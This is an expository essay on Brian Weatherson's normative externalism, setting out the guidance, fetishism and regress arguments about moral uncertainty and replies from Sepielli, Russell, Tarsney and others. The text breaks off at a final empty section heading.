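# Brian Weatherson's rejection of the action-guidance requirement for moral norms

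## The demand that moral norms guide people who are morally uncertain

Brian Weatherson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, holds that what a person ought to do does not depend on her moral beliefs or on her evidence about which moral theory is true. Many of his opponents argue that people have to act before they have settled the hard questions of ethics, and that a norm that does not depend on their doubts seems to give them no guidance. They conclude that some moral norms, perhaps the most important ones, must be sensitive to those doubts. Weatherson rejects this conclusion in a 2014 paper, *Running Risks Morally*, and at greater length in a 2019 book, *Normative Externalism*.

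### Two ways of being unsure

Factual uncertainty is doubt about ordinary facts that bear on a decision, such as what a bottle contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses "moral uncertainty" to mean doubt about fundamental moral principles.

Weatherson compares a case of factual uncertainty with a case of moral uncertainty. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that she is fairly sure holds sweetening syrup. But a week ago she was keeping arsenic in a similar bottle, and she thinks, but isn't certain, that she threw the arsenic out. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She prefers steak, has studied the relevant biology and philosophy, and has concluded that eating meat is not wrong, though she has the doubts that anyone should have about a philosophical conclusion. Weatherson stipulates that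 the bottle does hold syrup and that eating meat is permissible. Both women have a safe alternative, but their only motive for taking it would be to hedge against something they think unlikely. So if either of them does wrong by going ahead, it can only be because she is being reckless.

Weatherson judges that Carla does something seriously wrong if she adds the syrup, even though it would harm nobody, and that Martha does nothing wrong if she eats the steak. He admits that this pair of judgments is not intuitive. His reasoning does not rely on Martha's confidence. In his view, she may eat the steak because eating it is permissible, and if it were impermissible, being nearly sure otherwise would not change that. He denies that she has to practice moral hedging, which means choosing an act because it is safer across the moral theories one thinks might be true.

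Weatherson draws the line by the kind of doubt a person has, regardless of topic. Suppose someone believes that killing is wrong because it kills a soul, and thinks there is a real chance that cows have souls. Her doubt is about what cows are like, so she is in Carla's position, and Weatherson agrees that she would act immorally if she ate the steak.

### Externalism and internalism

Weatherson calls his view normative externalism. It holds that the most important standards for judging acts and agents do not depend on what the agent believes, or has reason to believe, about those standards. They apply even to an agent who has false beliefs or misleading evidence about them. Weatherson says people with good principles should follow those principles "because they are good, not because they are one's own" (quoted in Field's 2020 review, *Normative Externalism by Brian Weatherson*).

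The words "most important" allow for lesser standards that do depend on what the agent believes. Suppose someone is almost sure that eating meat is wrong but eats it anyway for a tastier lunch, and suppose that eating meat is in fact permissible. In the 2014 paper Weatherson calls her a hypocrite and says that she reveals a bad character, but he doesn't have to say that she acted wrongly. Russell (2020), in a review of *Normative Externalism*, notes that the book also states the view more broadly, saying that moral norms are independent of what anyone thinks, or should think, they are.

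Normative internalism, the opposing view, holds that the most important standards depend on the agent's own moral beliefs or moral evidence. Russell distinguishes two forms. In the simpler form, what matters most is that people follow their own principles, whatever those are. Weatherson's main counterexample is Robespierre, who followed his principles through the Reign of Terror and should not have. In the more careful form, what matters most is that people follow the principles it is rational for them to accept. This form handles Robespierre better, because he had plenty of reason to think he had gone wrong, but Weatherson asks what "rational" means. If a principle only has to cohere with a person's other beliefs, a sufficiently coherent fanatic passes the test. If the person's evidence must actually support the principle, she may be unable to tell whether it does, and the standard is again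 external to her. Russell replies that there is a middle position, on which a person should do the best she can with the evidence she has and should have.

Two better-known doctrines are also called "internalism" but are separate from this debate. In the theory of motivation, internalism is the claim that anyone who genuinely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Weatherson takes no side on this claim in the 2014 paper. In the theory of justified belief, internalism is roughly the claim that whatever justifies a belief lies within the believer's mind. Russell points out that one could accept that claim and still be a normative externalist.

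Externalism is also not the view that only actual outcomes count. Carla's case already counts against that reading, and so does another pair of Weatherson's cases. Hannah takes her spouse to a nice restaurant for their anniversary. The restaurant has received bad supplies that day, and her spouse gets very sick. Hannibal, a character Weatherson takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, is a father in the 1950s with the sexist attitudes of his time. He sets up a college fund for his son but not for his daughter, who therefore cannot afford college. Both Hannah and Hannibal made things worse, and both acted well given what they believed at the time. When they later see their mistakes, Hannah should feel bad for her spouse but need not reproach herself, while Hannibal should feel ashamed and guilty.

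Weatherson thinks the simplest explanation is that Hannibal did wrong and Hannah did not. Both would have done wrong if only outcomes mattered, and neither would have if only their own beliefs mattered. On his intermediate standard, ignorance of fact, but not ignorance of morality, can change whether an act is wrong.

How much the pair proves depends on how closely guilt corresponds to wrongness. Russell suggests that externalism might be true of wrongness in some objective sense but false of blameworthiness, because a person who did the best she could seems blameless even when she acted wrongly. If so, whether Hannibal should feel guilty depends partly on how hard he had thought about his daughter's claims and what he was in a position to notice. An internalist about blame could then accept that Hannibal acted wrongly and still resist the rest of Weatherson's view.

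### The guidance argument

In the book Weatherson discusses three motivations for internalism: guidance, recklessness and symmetry. The last two are easiest to see together, in a pair of cases from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). In one, Susan is a doctor whose patient is equally likely to have either of two conditions. One drug would cure him completely if he has the first condition but kill him if he has the second, and another would do the reverse. A third would almost completely cure him either way. It would be reckless not to give him the third drug, although Susan knows that it is not the best one for him.

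In the companion case, Susan has a single vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. Giving it all to Anne would leave Anne with a welfare of 50, giving it all to Charlotte would leave Charlotte with 100, and in either case the other patient would get nothing. Splitting it would leave each with 49. Susan is certain that welfare should be added up, but thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts fully and that it counts for nothing. Averaged over those two possibilities, splitting the vial is worth 73.5 and each alternative is worth 50. Yet splitting is slightly wrong whichever possibility is true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think Susan would be morally reckless not to split the vial, just as she would be reckless not to give the third drug. The externalist has to disagree. Johnson King (2022), in *Who's Afraid of Normative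 Externalism?*, describes externalism as the position that a person unsure which moral theory is true should simply do what the true one requires. Here that means giving the whole vial to one patient.

The argument from guidance does not rely on a judgment about recklessness or on a similarity between the two kinds of doubt, and it would apply even to someone with no safe option. Weatherson gives the example of Zania. Pranksters have threatened to prank a hundred people in addition to Vicky unless Zania pranks Vicky herself. Pranking Vicky would have the best consequences, but it might amount to using her as a mere means, and Zania does not know which consideration should take priority. Weatherson answers that she should perform the prank if consequentialism is true and should not if the deontological theory is true, and that there is no more to say. Russell objects that this "offers Zania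 no guidance at all".

Weatherson gives the objection only three sentences in the 2014 paper. A fuller reconstruction runs as follows:

1. The most important moral norms must be able to guide the agents they apply to, including those who are unsure which moral theory is true.
2. "Do what is right" cannot guide someone who is unsure what is right.
3. So the most important moral norms must be sensitive to the agent's moral beliefs or moral evidence.

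The argument has a gap. Its premises rule out "do what is right" as one of the most important norms, but not every other norm that ignores the agent's moral outlook. The conclusion follows only if all such norms fail in the same way. An externalist has no reason to grant this quickly, because the norm he thinks applies to Zania is a first-order norm, a norm about how to act. It might be "maximize welfare" or "never use a person merely as a means", depending on which is true, and both have much more content than "do what is right".

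The argument also depends on what guidance is. If Zania tossed a coin and happened to do what the true theory requires, she would conform to its norm without being guided by it. Guidance seems to require at least that she follow the norm, doing what it requires because of the considerations that matter according to it. The main dispute over premise 2 is whether she must also know that the norm is true.

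Premise 1 has a strong and a weak version. Bradley (2026), in *Internalism without cartesianism privilege*, states the strong one, that norms must be able to guide us. (His "internalism" is the thesis that what we ought to do depends on our internal mental states. He is mainly concerned with norms of belief, but he thinks the arguments extend to other norms.) Taken without exceptions, the strong premise disqualifies any norm that leaves even one of the agents it applies to without guidance.

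Sepielli (2016) gives the weak version in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*. He holds that it is valuable to have norms to guide our actions under uncertainty, including moral uncertainty, and that only norms sensitive to moral uncertainty are suited to this. He takes this as a strong reason to believe that at least some norms of that kind are true. Occasional failures do not undermine this argument, since a norm that sometimes fails to guide can still be well worth having.

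The weak premise also supports only a weaker conclusion, that some norms sensitive to moral uncertainty are true, and leaves open whether they are the most important ones. Sepielli doesn't need to claim that they are. He uses "should" in an objective sense, in which what we should do depends on which moral views are correct, and in a subjective sense, in which it depends on how probable the various views are. Weatherson's definition of externalism could allow for a true but minor subjective norm, so the disagreement is about whether the subjective "should" matters much. The step from "valuable" to "true" also needs some defence. A cure for every disease would be valuable, but that is no evidence that one exists. Sepielli's argument works only if norms differ from cures in this respect, perhaps because guiding action is part of what norms are for.

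There are three ways to answer the guidance argument. One is to deny premise 1 and hold that a norm can be true, and matter more than any other, whether or not people in doubt can use it. Hughes takes a similar position about belief in *Epistemology Without Guidance*, arguing that considerations of guidance have no role in choosing between epistemological theories. This is the most direct reply but also the hardest to accept, because it allows that morality may give Zania no guidance.

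A second answer denies premise 2 and the assumption that connects it to the next step. Perhaps a person can respond to someone's suffering, or to a promise she has made, without first establishing that a theory about suffering or promises is true. Weatherson holds that externalism does offer some guidance, and he argues separately that being moved by rightness as such is somewhat fetishistic.

The remaining answer is to show that internalist norms also fail premise 1. Internalists propose second-order norms, which are norms about how to act when unsure which first-order norm is true, but they disagree about which to adopt. Ted Lockhart favours the act most likely to be permissible and Sepielli the act with the highest expected moral value, and a person can be as unsure between these two rules as Zania is between her theories. Even norms about one's own mind can fail to guide. Bradley, who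 defends internalism, grants that this is possible for any norm whose condition holds in some cases and not in others. For example, a person who is only just cold may be unable to tell that she is cold, and so be unable to use a norm for people who are cold. These points are a serious problem for the strong version of premise 1, but much less of a problem for Sepielli's version, which requires only that some norms be useful to people in moral doubt.

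## Weatherson's case that externalist norms can be followed

Zania could have worked out Weatherson's verdict herself, but she doesn't know whether consequentialism or the deontological theory is true, so she doesn't know which half of the verdict applies to her. Russell describes a second, similar case from the book. A woman can help her friend obtain an abortion, report her to the authorities, or do nothing, and she isn't sure whether the abortion would be morally like killing a three-year-old. Doing nothing avoids the worst outcome on either view, but Weatherson thinks she should either help or report her friend, depending on which is really right.

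Russell compares this with a scene in Spike Lee's film *Do the Right Thing*. A respected old man tells Mookie always to do the right thing. Later a mob gathers, and Mookie must either let it attack the pizzeria owner Sal and his son or turn its anger on the pizzeria. He throws a trash can through the window, and the mob wrecks the building but leaves the two men unharmed. Russell thinks this was probably the right choice, but that the old man's advice did nothing to help Mookie make it.

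Russell also reports that Weatherson says elsewhere in the book that externalism does offer guidance, but she does not give his reasons. The following reconstruction draws mostly on *Running Risks Morally*. It starts from the thought that the old man gave Mookie the wrong norm, since "Do the right thing" only describes whichever first-order norm is true. Barnett points out in *Rational Moral Ignorance* that if utilitarianism is true, the norm is "maximize expected utility". To use that norm, Mookie would have to think about who might get hurt and how badly, but not about whether utilitarianism is true.

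### Conforming, following and knowing

Suppose that promises bind people, and that someone has promised to return a book on Friday. If she returns it on Friday because she wants the shelf space, she conforms to the norm "keep your promises" but does not follow it. She follows it if she returns the book because she promised. She can do that without knowing that the norm is true. She may never have asked whether promises bind, or a clever argument may have convinced her that they don't.

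Barnett similarly distinguishes conformity, which depends only on what a person does, from guidance, which depends on how she deliberates. He imagines that morality consists in equal parts of promoting welfare and respecting autonomy. In his example, Opal always believes what her evidence supports, and her only goal is to promote welfare and respect autonomy, whether or not that is right. She will always conform to the true norm, although she may not know or care that it is true.

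Barnett uses Opal to make a point about conformity, but Opal also seems to follow the norm, since she thinks about welfare and autonomy every time she makes a decision, and those are exactly what matter according to the norm. An internalist who thinks that guidance requires knowledge has to deny that the norm guides her, which is hard to believe.

### Acting well without a theory

Weatherson also has more ordinary examples than Opal, who is a strange invention. A good person who sees a child drowning will dive in, if it is safe enough, because the child is valuable and needs rescuing, not because it is the right thing to do. This seems true, but it doesn't settle much, because most rescuers also believe that rescuing children is right, and an internalist can say that this belief influences them in the background.

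In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn him in, as everyone around him has taught him. Weatherson, relying on work by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, thinks that Huck acts to preserve a great good, Jim's freedom, and is beyond reproach. If Weatherson is right about Huck's motive, a person can follow a true norm while believing that it is false.

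The case depends heavily on that motive. If Huck helped Jim only because he liked his company, he conformed to the true norm by luck. For Weatherson's purposes, Huck must have been responding to Jim's freedom, or to something else that made helping him right.

People who act from conscience are harder for Weatherson to explain. Some of them make large sacrifices and say they did it because it was right, and others admire them for it. Weatherson responds that each of them values something else, perhaps welfare, freedom, justice or keeping promises, and acts on that value. Even when the person can't say what the value is, Weatherson thinks he has to hold that her motive is the feature that makes the act right, and not its rightness. He admits that this is awkward, because she wouldn't describe her motive that way, but adds that people don't have perfect access to their motives.

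This is a coherent claim about conscience, but it isn't evidence for his view, because the same behavior fits the more natural description equally well. It also implies that if people can be wrong about their own motives, they can follow a norm without being able to tell that they are. An externalist can accept this, but someone who wanted a norm to consult when in doubt will feel that Weatherson has changed the subject.

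### Whether this helps Zania

The rescuer and Huck already care about the right things and act on what they care about. Zania cares about the right things too. She wants to spare a hundred people, and she doesn't want to use Vicky as a mere means. But she has no view about which matters more, and telling her to respond to both doesn't help.

Externalism can still offer Zania some guidance. Weatherson holds that people who ask what is right when making a decision are usually trying to reconcile conflicting values. On this account, Zania should think about how bad the pranks would be, what is objectionable about using someone, and whether the objection applies to something as minor as a prank. None of this requires a norm about moral uncertainty, and a sensible friend would give her the same kind of help. But she may have to act before her thinking settles the question. Externalism then still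 implies that one of the two options is the one she should take, and she has no way of telling which.

Sepielli isn't satisfied with this account of moral inquiry either. He presumes that Weatherson has in mind reconciling values well, and he doubts that this differs from trying to find out what is good. He also asks how the account would apply to someone who takes utilitarianism seriously, and so doesn't accept that there are several basic values to reconcile.

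Barnett describes the limits of externalist guidance using the case of Frances. Several trustworthy Kantians have convinced her, reasonably but falsely, that lying is always wrong. She now has to decide whether to lie to a would-be murderer to save her friend. The externalist norm requires the lie. Frances could well tell it, and Barnett thinks that most people in her position would, but only because she happens to care about the right thing. Anyone who hasn't solved ethics has to hope that she does too. (Barnett argues that the main internalist alternative turns out to be no easier to follow.)

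Hicks argues in *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons* that this kind of luck is a problem, though this isn't obvious. Someone who doesn't know where the grocery store is might take the road that leads there, but she would arrive by accident. Similarly, someone who is unsure whether she may eat animals might abstain, and if abstaining is right, she would have done the right thing by accident.

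But whether a success is accidental depends on the goal. The rescuer's goal is to get the child out of the water, and she doesn't achieve that by accident. Her success looks accidental only if her goal was to do the right thing under that description, and Weatherson denies that good people need to have that goal. This seems a good reply in the rescuer's case but a worse one in Zania's, because Zania has two goals and can't achieve both. If she pursues the one that should take priority, that will be partly luck.

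### The fetishism argument

Internalist norms seem to offer Zania more guidance. If she accepted the norm "maximize expected moral value", for example, she could assign a probability to each theory and work out an answer. Weatherson objects that a person could use such a norm only if she had an unattractive motive.

The objection relies on the distinction between de re and de dicto moral motivation. Hicks illustrates it with a case in which people are morally obligated to give their extra money to charity. Alicia wants to give hers away and doesn't think much about obligations. Albert wants to meet his obligations, isn't sure whether they include giving to charity, and would rather keep the money. Alicia wants to do what is right de re, while Albert wants to do it only de dicto.

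Weatherson begins with a case about self-interest. Bob has a colleague who thinks welfare consists entirely in love and the appreciation of beauty. Bob is almost sure this is wrong, and Weatherson stipulates that welfare in fact consists in health, happiness and friendship. Visual art doesn't move Bob, and he has already learned what he can from it. One evening he could stop at a gallery on his way home with almost no inconvenience, but he takes a slightly shorter route instead.

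If people should hedge about welfare, Bob has made a mistake, since the visit might have done him a lot of good and skipping it gained him almost nothing. Weatherson thinks Bob is perfectly rational. It is irrational to risk the things that actually make up one's welfare for no gain, so a man who might be putting arsenic in his own cake should leave the syrup out. But it doesn't follow that it is irrational to risk anything that might be part of welfare. Bob's only possible reason to go to the gallery was concern for his welfare, whatever that turns out to be. Weatherson finds that motive perverse, because healthy people want the things that make up a good life.

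He then applies the same reasoning to Martha, who is almost sure that she may eat the steak. If she orders the tofu just to be safe, she isn't doing it for the cow, because she doesn't value the cow's interests over her dinner and, by stipulation, doesn't have to. Her motive must be to avoid wrongdoing, whatever wrongdoing turns out to be. Weatherson takes the criticism of this motive from Michael Smith, who holds that good people care directly about things like honesty, fairness and the well-being of their friends, and that caring only about doing what is right, de dicto, is a fetish. Weatherson himself thinks that rightness as such should be no part of anyone's motivation, though he says his argument needs only the weaker claim that it should not be the only motive.

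Weatherson's most persuasive case adapts one from the philosopher D. Moller. Frank, the dean of a medical school, is choosing between two research plans. Plan A would save him a little paperwork, but four of the ten members of his ethics committee think it would be a moral catastrophe, and all ten think plan B is fine. It seems terrible for Frank to choose plan A.

Weatherson replies that the four members may know something about the plan's effects that Frank doesn't, in which case his uncertainty is partly factual and he should listen to them. But suppose everyone knows exactly what plan A involves. It passes every moral test except Kant's categorical imperative, and the four are Kantians with a new reply to their critics. Weatherson thinks their opinion should then make no difference to Frank, who knew all along that the plan failed Kant's test. This is more plausible than the verdict about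 Martha, but perhaps because the dispute now sounds academic. If the four were worried about what the plan would do to patients, they would be harder to ignore, even if Frank knew all the same facts.

Sepielli's main reply is that hedging doesn't require de dicto motivation. Suppose Martha thinks it 50 percent likely that people have moral reasons not to cause animal suffering. The cow's suffering itself can then move her, though less than it would if she were certain. This would be ordinary, since people drive to stores they think might be open. Smith himself holds that the force of a moral judgment depends on both its importance and the person's confidence in it.

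Martha would still be more likely to explain her choice by saying that eating meat might be wrong than by mentioning the cow. Sepielli thinks this is because, in conversation, people would take her to be sure that the cow's interests count if she cited only those interests.

Weatherson gives a partial answer with the case of Annie, who receives evidence that makes her slightly more confident that her brother Jack did something horrible. She would not value their relationship if he had done it, but she is still almost sure that he is innocent, and she values it as much as before. So a small change in a person's confidence about what is valuable need not change what she values. But Sepielli only needs a person's confidence to be able to affect her motives, and Annie's case doesn't rule that out. Sepielli has the better argument about whether hedging requires de dicto motivation.

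Weatherson also concedes that a person can respectably avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might be free-riding, since these are more specific than wrongness. He thinks such considerations are often easy to outweigh. Sepielli replies that others are harder to outweigh. Martha, for example, might be trying not to do something tantamount to murder, and Zania might be trying not to use Vicky as a mere means.

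Sepielli also argues that a bad motive would not show that a norm is false. A person's motives may affect how much credit she deserves, but nobody would tell her to avoid an otherwise advisable act because she would do it for a bad reason. If he is right, the fetishism argument could at most show that there is something unattractive about people who use internalist norms.

However, one implication of Sepielli's account of Martha helps the externalist. His Martha responds directly to the cow's suffering without knowing whether it matters morally, so he too thinks that a consideration can guide someone who doesn't know the true theory. He and Weatherson disagree about how strongly she should respond. Weatherson thinks this depends on how much the cow's suffering actually matters, while Sepielli thinks it depends on her confidence and on the second-order norm she accepts, so a cautious person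 and a risk-neutral one could respond differently even if they were equally confident. Zania could start applying Sepielli's standard today if she had settled on a second-order norm, but she could apply Weatherson's only to the extent that she already gives things their proper weight.

### Principles that guide people badly

Another of Weatherson's arguments doesn't depend on showing that externalist norms can guide. He thinks people should live up to the correct principles, and that it isn't important whether they live up to their own. His example of Antoine is close to Zania's case. A prankster threatens to prank 101 people unless Antoine pranks one of them himself. Antoine isn't torn, and he concludes that the prankster should die.

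A norm like "do what you believe is right" guides Antoine perfectly well, as it guided Robespierre, but Weatherson regards Antoine as a villain and Robespierre as a monster. The abstract of *Normative Externalism* adds that living up to one's own principles looks less attractive when they would lead to riskier or more aggressive action than the correct principles.

These cases show that a norm can guide people without being important. But the guidance argument's premise is only that a norm must be able to guide people in order to be important. An internalist can therefore agree about Antoine and look for a norm that guides people without endorsing murder. The obvious candidate is "follow the principles that it is rational for you to accept", which raises Weatherson's question about what "rational" means again.

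If coherence is enough for rationality, the norm still directs a coherent Antoine to kill. If his evidence must really support his principles, he can't easily use the norm to discover his mistake, because he already thinks it does. "Follow the principles your evidence really supports" is about as useful to him as "follow the true theory" is to Zania.

The second half of the dilemma is less damaging if norms only have to be useful to many people, not everyone. A norm that fails to correct Antoine might still help Zania, who knows that she is unsure and is willing to look at her evidence again. Weatherson would need to show that people are generally no better at judging what their moral evidence supports than at judging which theory is true, and Antoine's case alone doesn't show that.

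Russell finds his middle position, doing the best one can, in the book's discussion of Descartes, who wrote to Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia that a person who makes a good-faith effort to do her best has no cause to repent of what she did. She might still regret the results. This standard requires more than thinking that the evidence is on one's side. Russell suggests that neither Antoine nor Robespierre met it, because Antoine had not given the matter enough thought and Robespierre, who executed people on flimsy pretexts, ignored what was in front of him. Huck might have done his best. If he had turned Jim in after carefully weighing what his elders told him against what he had learned from knowing Jim, Russell thinks he would have acted wrongly but without blame.

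This works well for Robespierre, but less clearly for Antoine. We can imagine an Antoine who reflects for weeks and reaches the same conclusion, and Russell's standard would seem to excuse him. Perhaps it should, if the standard only concerns blame, and an externalist about wrongness could accept that. Weatherson can't, because, according to Russell, he holds that anyone who acts wrongly is to some extent blameworthy.

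The standard also gives little guidance on how to act. It requires Zania to think carefully first, but if she has done so and is still unsure, it doesn't help her decide whether to prank Vicky. Russell raises this worry himself and suggests that further thought might produce something more substantive, such as a pluralistic theory of what is right. He notes that Weatherson says he accepts such a theory. Under such a theory, Zania should weigh the pranks on a hundred people against the wrong of using Vicky, and an externalist could have advised her to do that from the beginning.

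## The regress argument and how it differs

Sepielli can tell Zania to maximize expected moral value, which is more definite than telling her to think carefully. But this rule helps only if she accepts it, and philosophers who want a rule for morally uncertain people disagree about which one to adopt. In the 2014 paper, Weatherson turns their disagreement into an argument against internalism. He argues that people who demand guidance from moral norms can't satisfy the demand themselves, so his argument doesn't require him to show that anyone can follow externalist norms.

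### Four options and three rules

In Weatherson's schematic example, an agent has to choose between options A, B, C and D. A is the right option, and a fully informed internalist would choose it, but the agent thinks A would be completely horrible. She divides her credence, or degree of confidence, between three moral theories: 0.5 in X, 0.1 in Y and 0.4 in Z. The table gives the value each theory assigns to B, C and D. A theory permits an option if it assigns that option a value of zero or more.

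| Option | X (0.5) | Y (0.1) | Z (0.4) | Chance of being permissible | Expected moral value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

Theories X and Y permit B, so its chance of being permissible is 0.5 + 0.1. The expected value of D is (0.5 × −1) + (0.1 × −5) + (0.4 × 0), or −1. (The paper prints −2, a slip that doesn't change the ranking.)

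The agent reads Lockhart, who according to Weatherson would have her do whatever is most likely to be permissible. That is B. Then she reads Sepielli, who would have her maximize expected moral value. That is D. Each rule also ranks the other's favorite last. (Tarsney (2019), in *Metanormative Regress*, says that Lockhart considered the first rule and rejected it, but the example works as long as someone could reasonably hold it.)

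She could try to work out which rule is better, but that is as hard as settling the dispute between Lockhart and Sepielli. Eventually she compromises by avoiding any option that a plausible rule for moral uncertainty ranks worst. Lockhart's rule ranks D worst and Sepielli's ranks B worst, so she chooses C.

The compromise works only if she has already set A aside. She thinks A is horrible, so both rules would presumably rank it last, and the compromise would then exclude only A. She can easily fix this by dismissing A first and applying the compromise to what remains. But that is a further decision about how to handle moral doubt, and neither Lockhart's rule nor Sepielli's requires it.

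### Why some standard has to be external

Suppose Sepielli's rule is the true second-order norm. Then the agent should have chosen D. She knew about the rule, took it seriously, and in good faith did something else. If Sepielli says she chose wrongly, he judges her by a standard she doesn't accept, which is what internalists dislike about Weatherson's verdict on Zania. If he says she chose correctly because she was unsure of his rule, he needs a third-order norm for people who are unsure about second-order norms. She could be unsure about that one too, and so on without end.

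Drawing on work by Elizabeth Harman, Weatherson concludes that "every theorist has to be a little bit externalist". Just as Jeremy Bentham has to say something about people who doubt utilitarianism, Sepielli has to say something about people who doubt his rule. Weatherson adds that if some standard must apply even to people who reject it, it should be one about what is valuable in the world, not a technical standard for resolving moral uncertainty. The example doesn't support this further claim, because it shows at most that some norm has to be external, not which one.

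Tarsney distinguishes two arguments for that conclusion. One, which involves no regress, is that whatever rationality requires, it requires of everyone, including people who doubt that it does. Tarsney thinks Weatherson's argument is close to this one. That seems right, since the four-option example stops after three levels.

The other argument needs the whole hierarchy. Suppose that every norm is internal, in the sense that it applies only to people who believe it strongly enough. Tarsney then reasons roughly as follows:

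1. A person may rationally choose an option only if some true norm that applies to her permits it.
2. If every norm is internal, and she gives some credence to a rival norm of the same order that forbids the option, then she also needs a higher-order norm that permits the option in light of her doubt.
3. She ought to have doubts like this at every order, because nobody is entitled to complete certainty about basic norms.
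4. So if every norm is internal, a perfectly rational person may never do anything.
5. A perfectly rational person may sometimes do something, so at least one norm is external.

Tarsney states this for ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power. He extends it to ordinary people by arguing that internalism demands more deliberation than externalism, so it would be odd if internalism were true only of people who are worse at deliberating.

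Premise 2 is the easiest to resist. An internalist could hold that a rule applies to anyone who is, say, 90 percent confident in it. That would stop the regress for some people, but not for someone evenly divided between Lockhart and Sepielli. Tarsney mentions this reply but doesn't pursue it.

Another hope is that at some level all the norms a person finds plausible will agree about what she may do. A theorem by Trammell guarantees this under strong assumptions, but only beyond all the finite levels. The theorem assumes that each higher-order norm gives an option a value strictly between the highest and lowest values the option gets one level down. It also assumes that the norms assign numerical values. As Tarsney points out, the rule of doing what is most likely to be permissible doesn't obviously assign such values, so the agent in Weatherson's example can't rely on the theorem.

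The abstract of *Normative Externalism* describes a regress with a different source. A person may be sure of her principles and still find it hard to know what they require. Should she do what she thinks they require, or what they actually require? Weatherson holds that both answers lead to problems. Suppose Zania accepts Sepielli's rule but makes an arithmetic mistake. If she should do what the rule requires, she is subject to a standard that she can't tell she is breaking. If she should do what she thinks it requires, she has a new principle, "do what you think your principles require", and the same question arises about that principle. This problem would remain even if internalists persuaded everyone to accept the same second-order norm.

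### Hypocrisy without a regress

Weatherson has to show that the regress argument doesn't also count against his own view. He says that someone who eats meat against her own principles is a hypocrite. Whether she is one depends on what she believes, so he seems to have accepted the kind of norm that led to the regress.

Weatherson replies that what counts as hypocrisy doesn't depend on what the person thinks counts as hypocrisy. He imagines two people whose beliefs and values support doing B, but who both mistakenly think they support doing C. The one who does C is a hypocrite without knowing it. The one who does B is not a hypocrite in the ordinary, first-order sense, though perhaps he is a second-order hypocrite, because he acts against his own view of what his values support. There could also be third-order and fourth-order hypocrites. Weatherson accepts all of these higher-order kinds,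 and says that they aren't the worst offences.

The orders of hypocrisy also form an endless series, but this one is harmless. An internalist who wants every norm to depend on the agent's doubts has to deal with her doubts at one level before any norm at that level applies to her. On Weatherson's view, the agent doesn't have to work through the orders of hypocrisy before acting, because the first-order norm already settles what she ought to do.

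An internalist could copy this move. She could say that everyone should maximize expected moral value, whatever they think of that rule, and that people who act against their own third-order views have a minor fault. She would then be slightly externalist, but one level higher than Weatherson.

In the 2019 book Weatherson goes further and argues that hypocrisy isn't a vice. According to Russell, Weatherson's reason is that we wish people like Robespierre had been more hypocritical and failed to live up to their principles. Russell himself suggests that hypocrisy may be a vice only when the principles are good.

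### How the two arguments fit together

In the regress argument, Weatherson grants the demand for guidance and tries to show that internalists can't meet it either, which does not help Zania. In the followability argument, he argues that externalist norms do guide people in the sense that matters, since Huck and the rescuer can follow a norm, and not just conform to it, without knowing that it is true.

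If a norm guides only those who know that it is true, the followability argument fails, but the regress argument gets stronger. Hardly anyone knows which second-order norm is true, so by this test internalist norms guide almost nobody in moral doubt. Both internalists and externalists would have to admit that morality may not guide Zania. The strong version of the guidance requirement would disqualify nearly every norm on either side, which is a good reason to drop it.

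Suppose instead that the regress argument fails, perhaps because someone finds a second-order norm that nobody can reasonably doubt. Huck would still have followed a true norm that he believed to be false. But externalists could no longer say that their opponents face the same problem, and Zania would have a norm she could apply today.

The two arguments are also in tension. If people can follow a norm without knowing that it is true, they can follow Sepielli's rule in the same way. They would only have to respond to what matters according to the rule, namely how likely each theory is and how much is at stake if it is correct. Someone who does this avoids the regress, even if she would doubt the rule on reflection.

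So Weatherson can't fully rely on both arguments, but he can combine them into a dilemma. If guidance requires knowing that the norm is true, norms of both kinds mostly fail to provide it. If guidance doesn't require that knowledge, norms of both kinds can provide it. Either way, the demand for guidance alone doesn't favor internalism. An internalist has to make the more modest claim that her norms guide more people, or guide them further.

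### Leaping later

Sepielli makes a modest claim of this kind in *Should You Look Before You Leap?*, a 2014 essay in The Philosophers' Magazine. He asks whether the regress makes every action a leap of faith, meaning an act under conscious uncertainty that no norm fully guides. His everyday experience suggests that it doesn't, and he explains this by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Dispositional uncertainty is the attitude he has toward any claim he wouldn't bet his life on. Conscious uncertainty involves feeling directionless while deliberating. He is only dispositionally uncertain about the strings of a guitar, so he can simply play a chord, but he is also consciously uncertain about the strings of a banjo, so he has to try to play one. On his account, people need norms only for the doubts they are conscious of, and they soon run out of such doubts.

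Sepielli doesn't think this is enough. He imagines a doctor who is unsure whether it is okay for a child to take a certain medicine. She drinks some coffee, feels a rush of confidence and writes the prescription. She is no longer consciously uncertain, but she is as reckless as if she had written it while still in doubt. The distinction explains how people can act without leaping, but not how they can avoid running moral risks. Unless they reach real certainty at some level, they will eventually take the sort of risk that second-order norms were meant to prevent.

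Sepielli concludes that second-order norms postpone recklessness without eliminating it, and that it is better to leap later. Leaps are not random, since the doctor knows not to prescribe turpentine, whatever else she is unsure about. A person who leaps usually relies on some second-order norm without noticing, for example by doing what seems most likely to be right. Once she notices the alternatives, acting on that norm alone would ignore others that she thinks might be correct. She does better to weigh them all, which means relying on a third-order norm. Sepielli also thinks she should consider which of them deserve weight, because he sees moral reasoning as a way of gathering evidence, and more evidence is almost always worth having.

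This account gives up the strong version of the guidance requirement, since every agent eventually reaches a point where she has no further guidance. Tarsney objects that the account implies that even an ideal reasoner could never fully satisfy the demands of rationality. An externalist objects that leaping later may be better from the agent's own perspective but need not bring her any closer to acting rightly. In the four-option example, the agent considers two second-order norms and then adopts a third-order compromise, but every option she takes seriously along the way is wrong.

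### One norm that binds everyone

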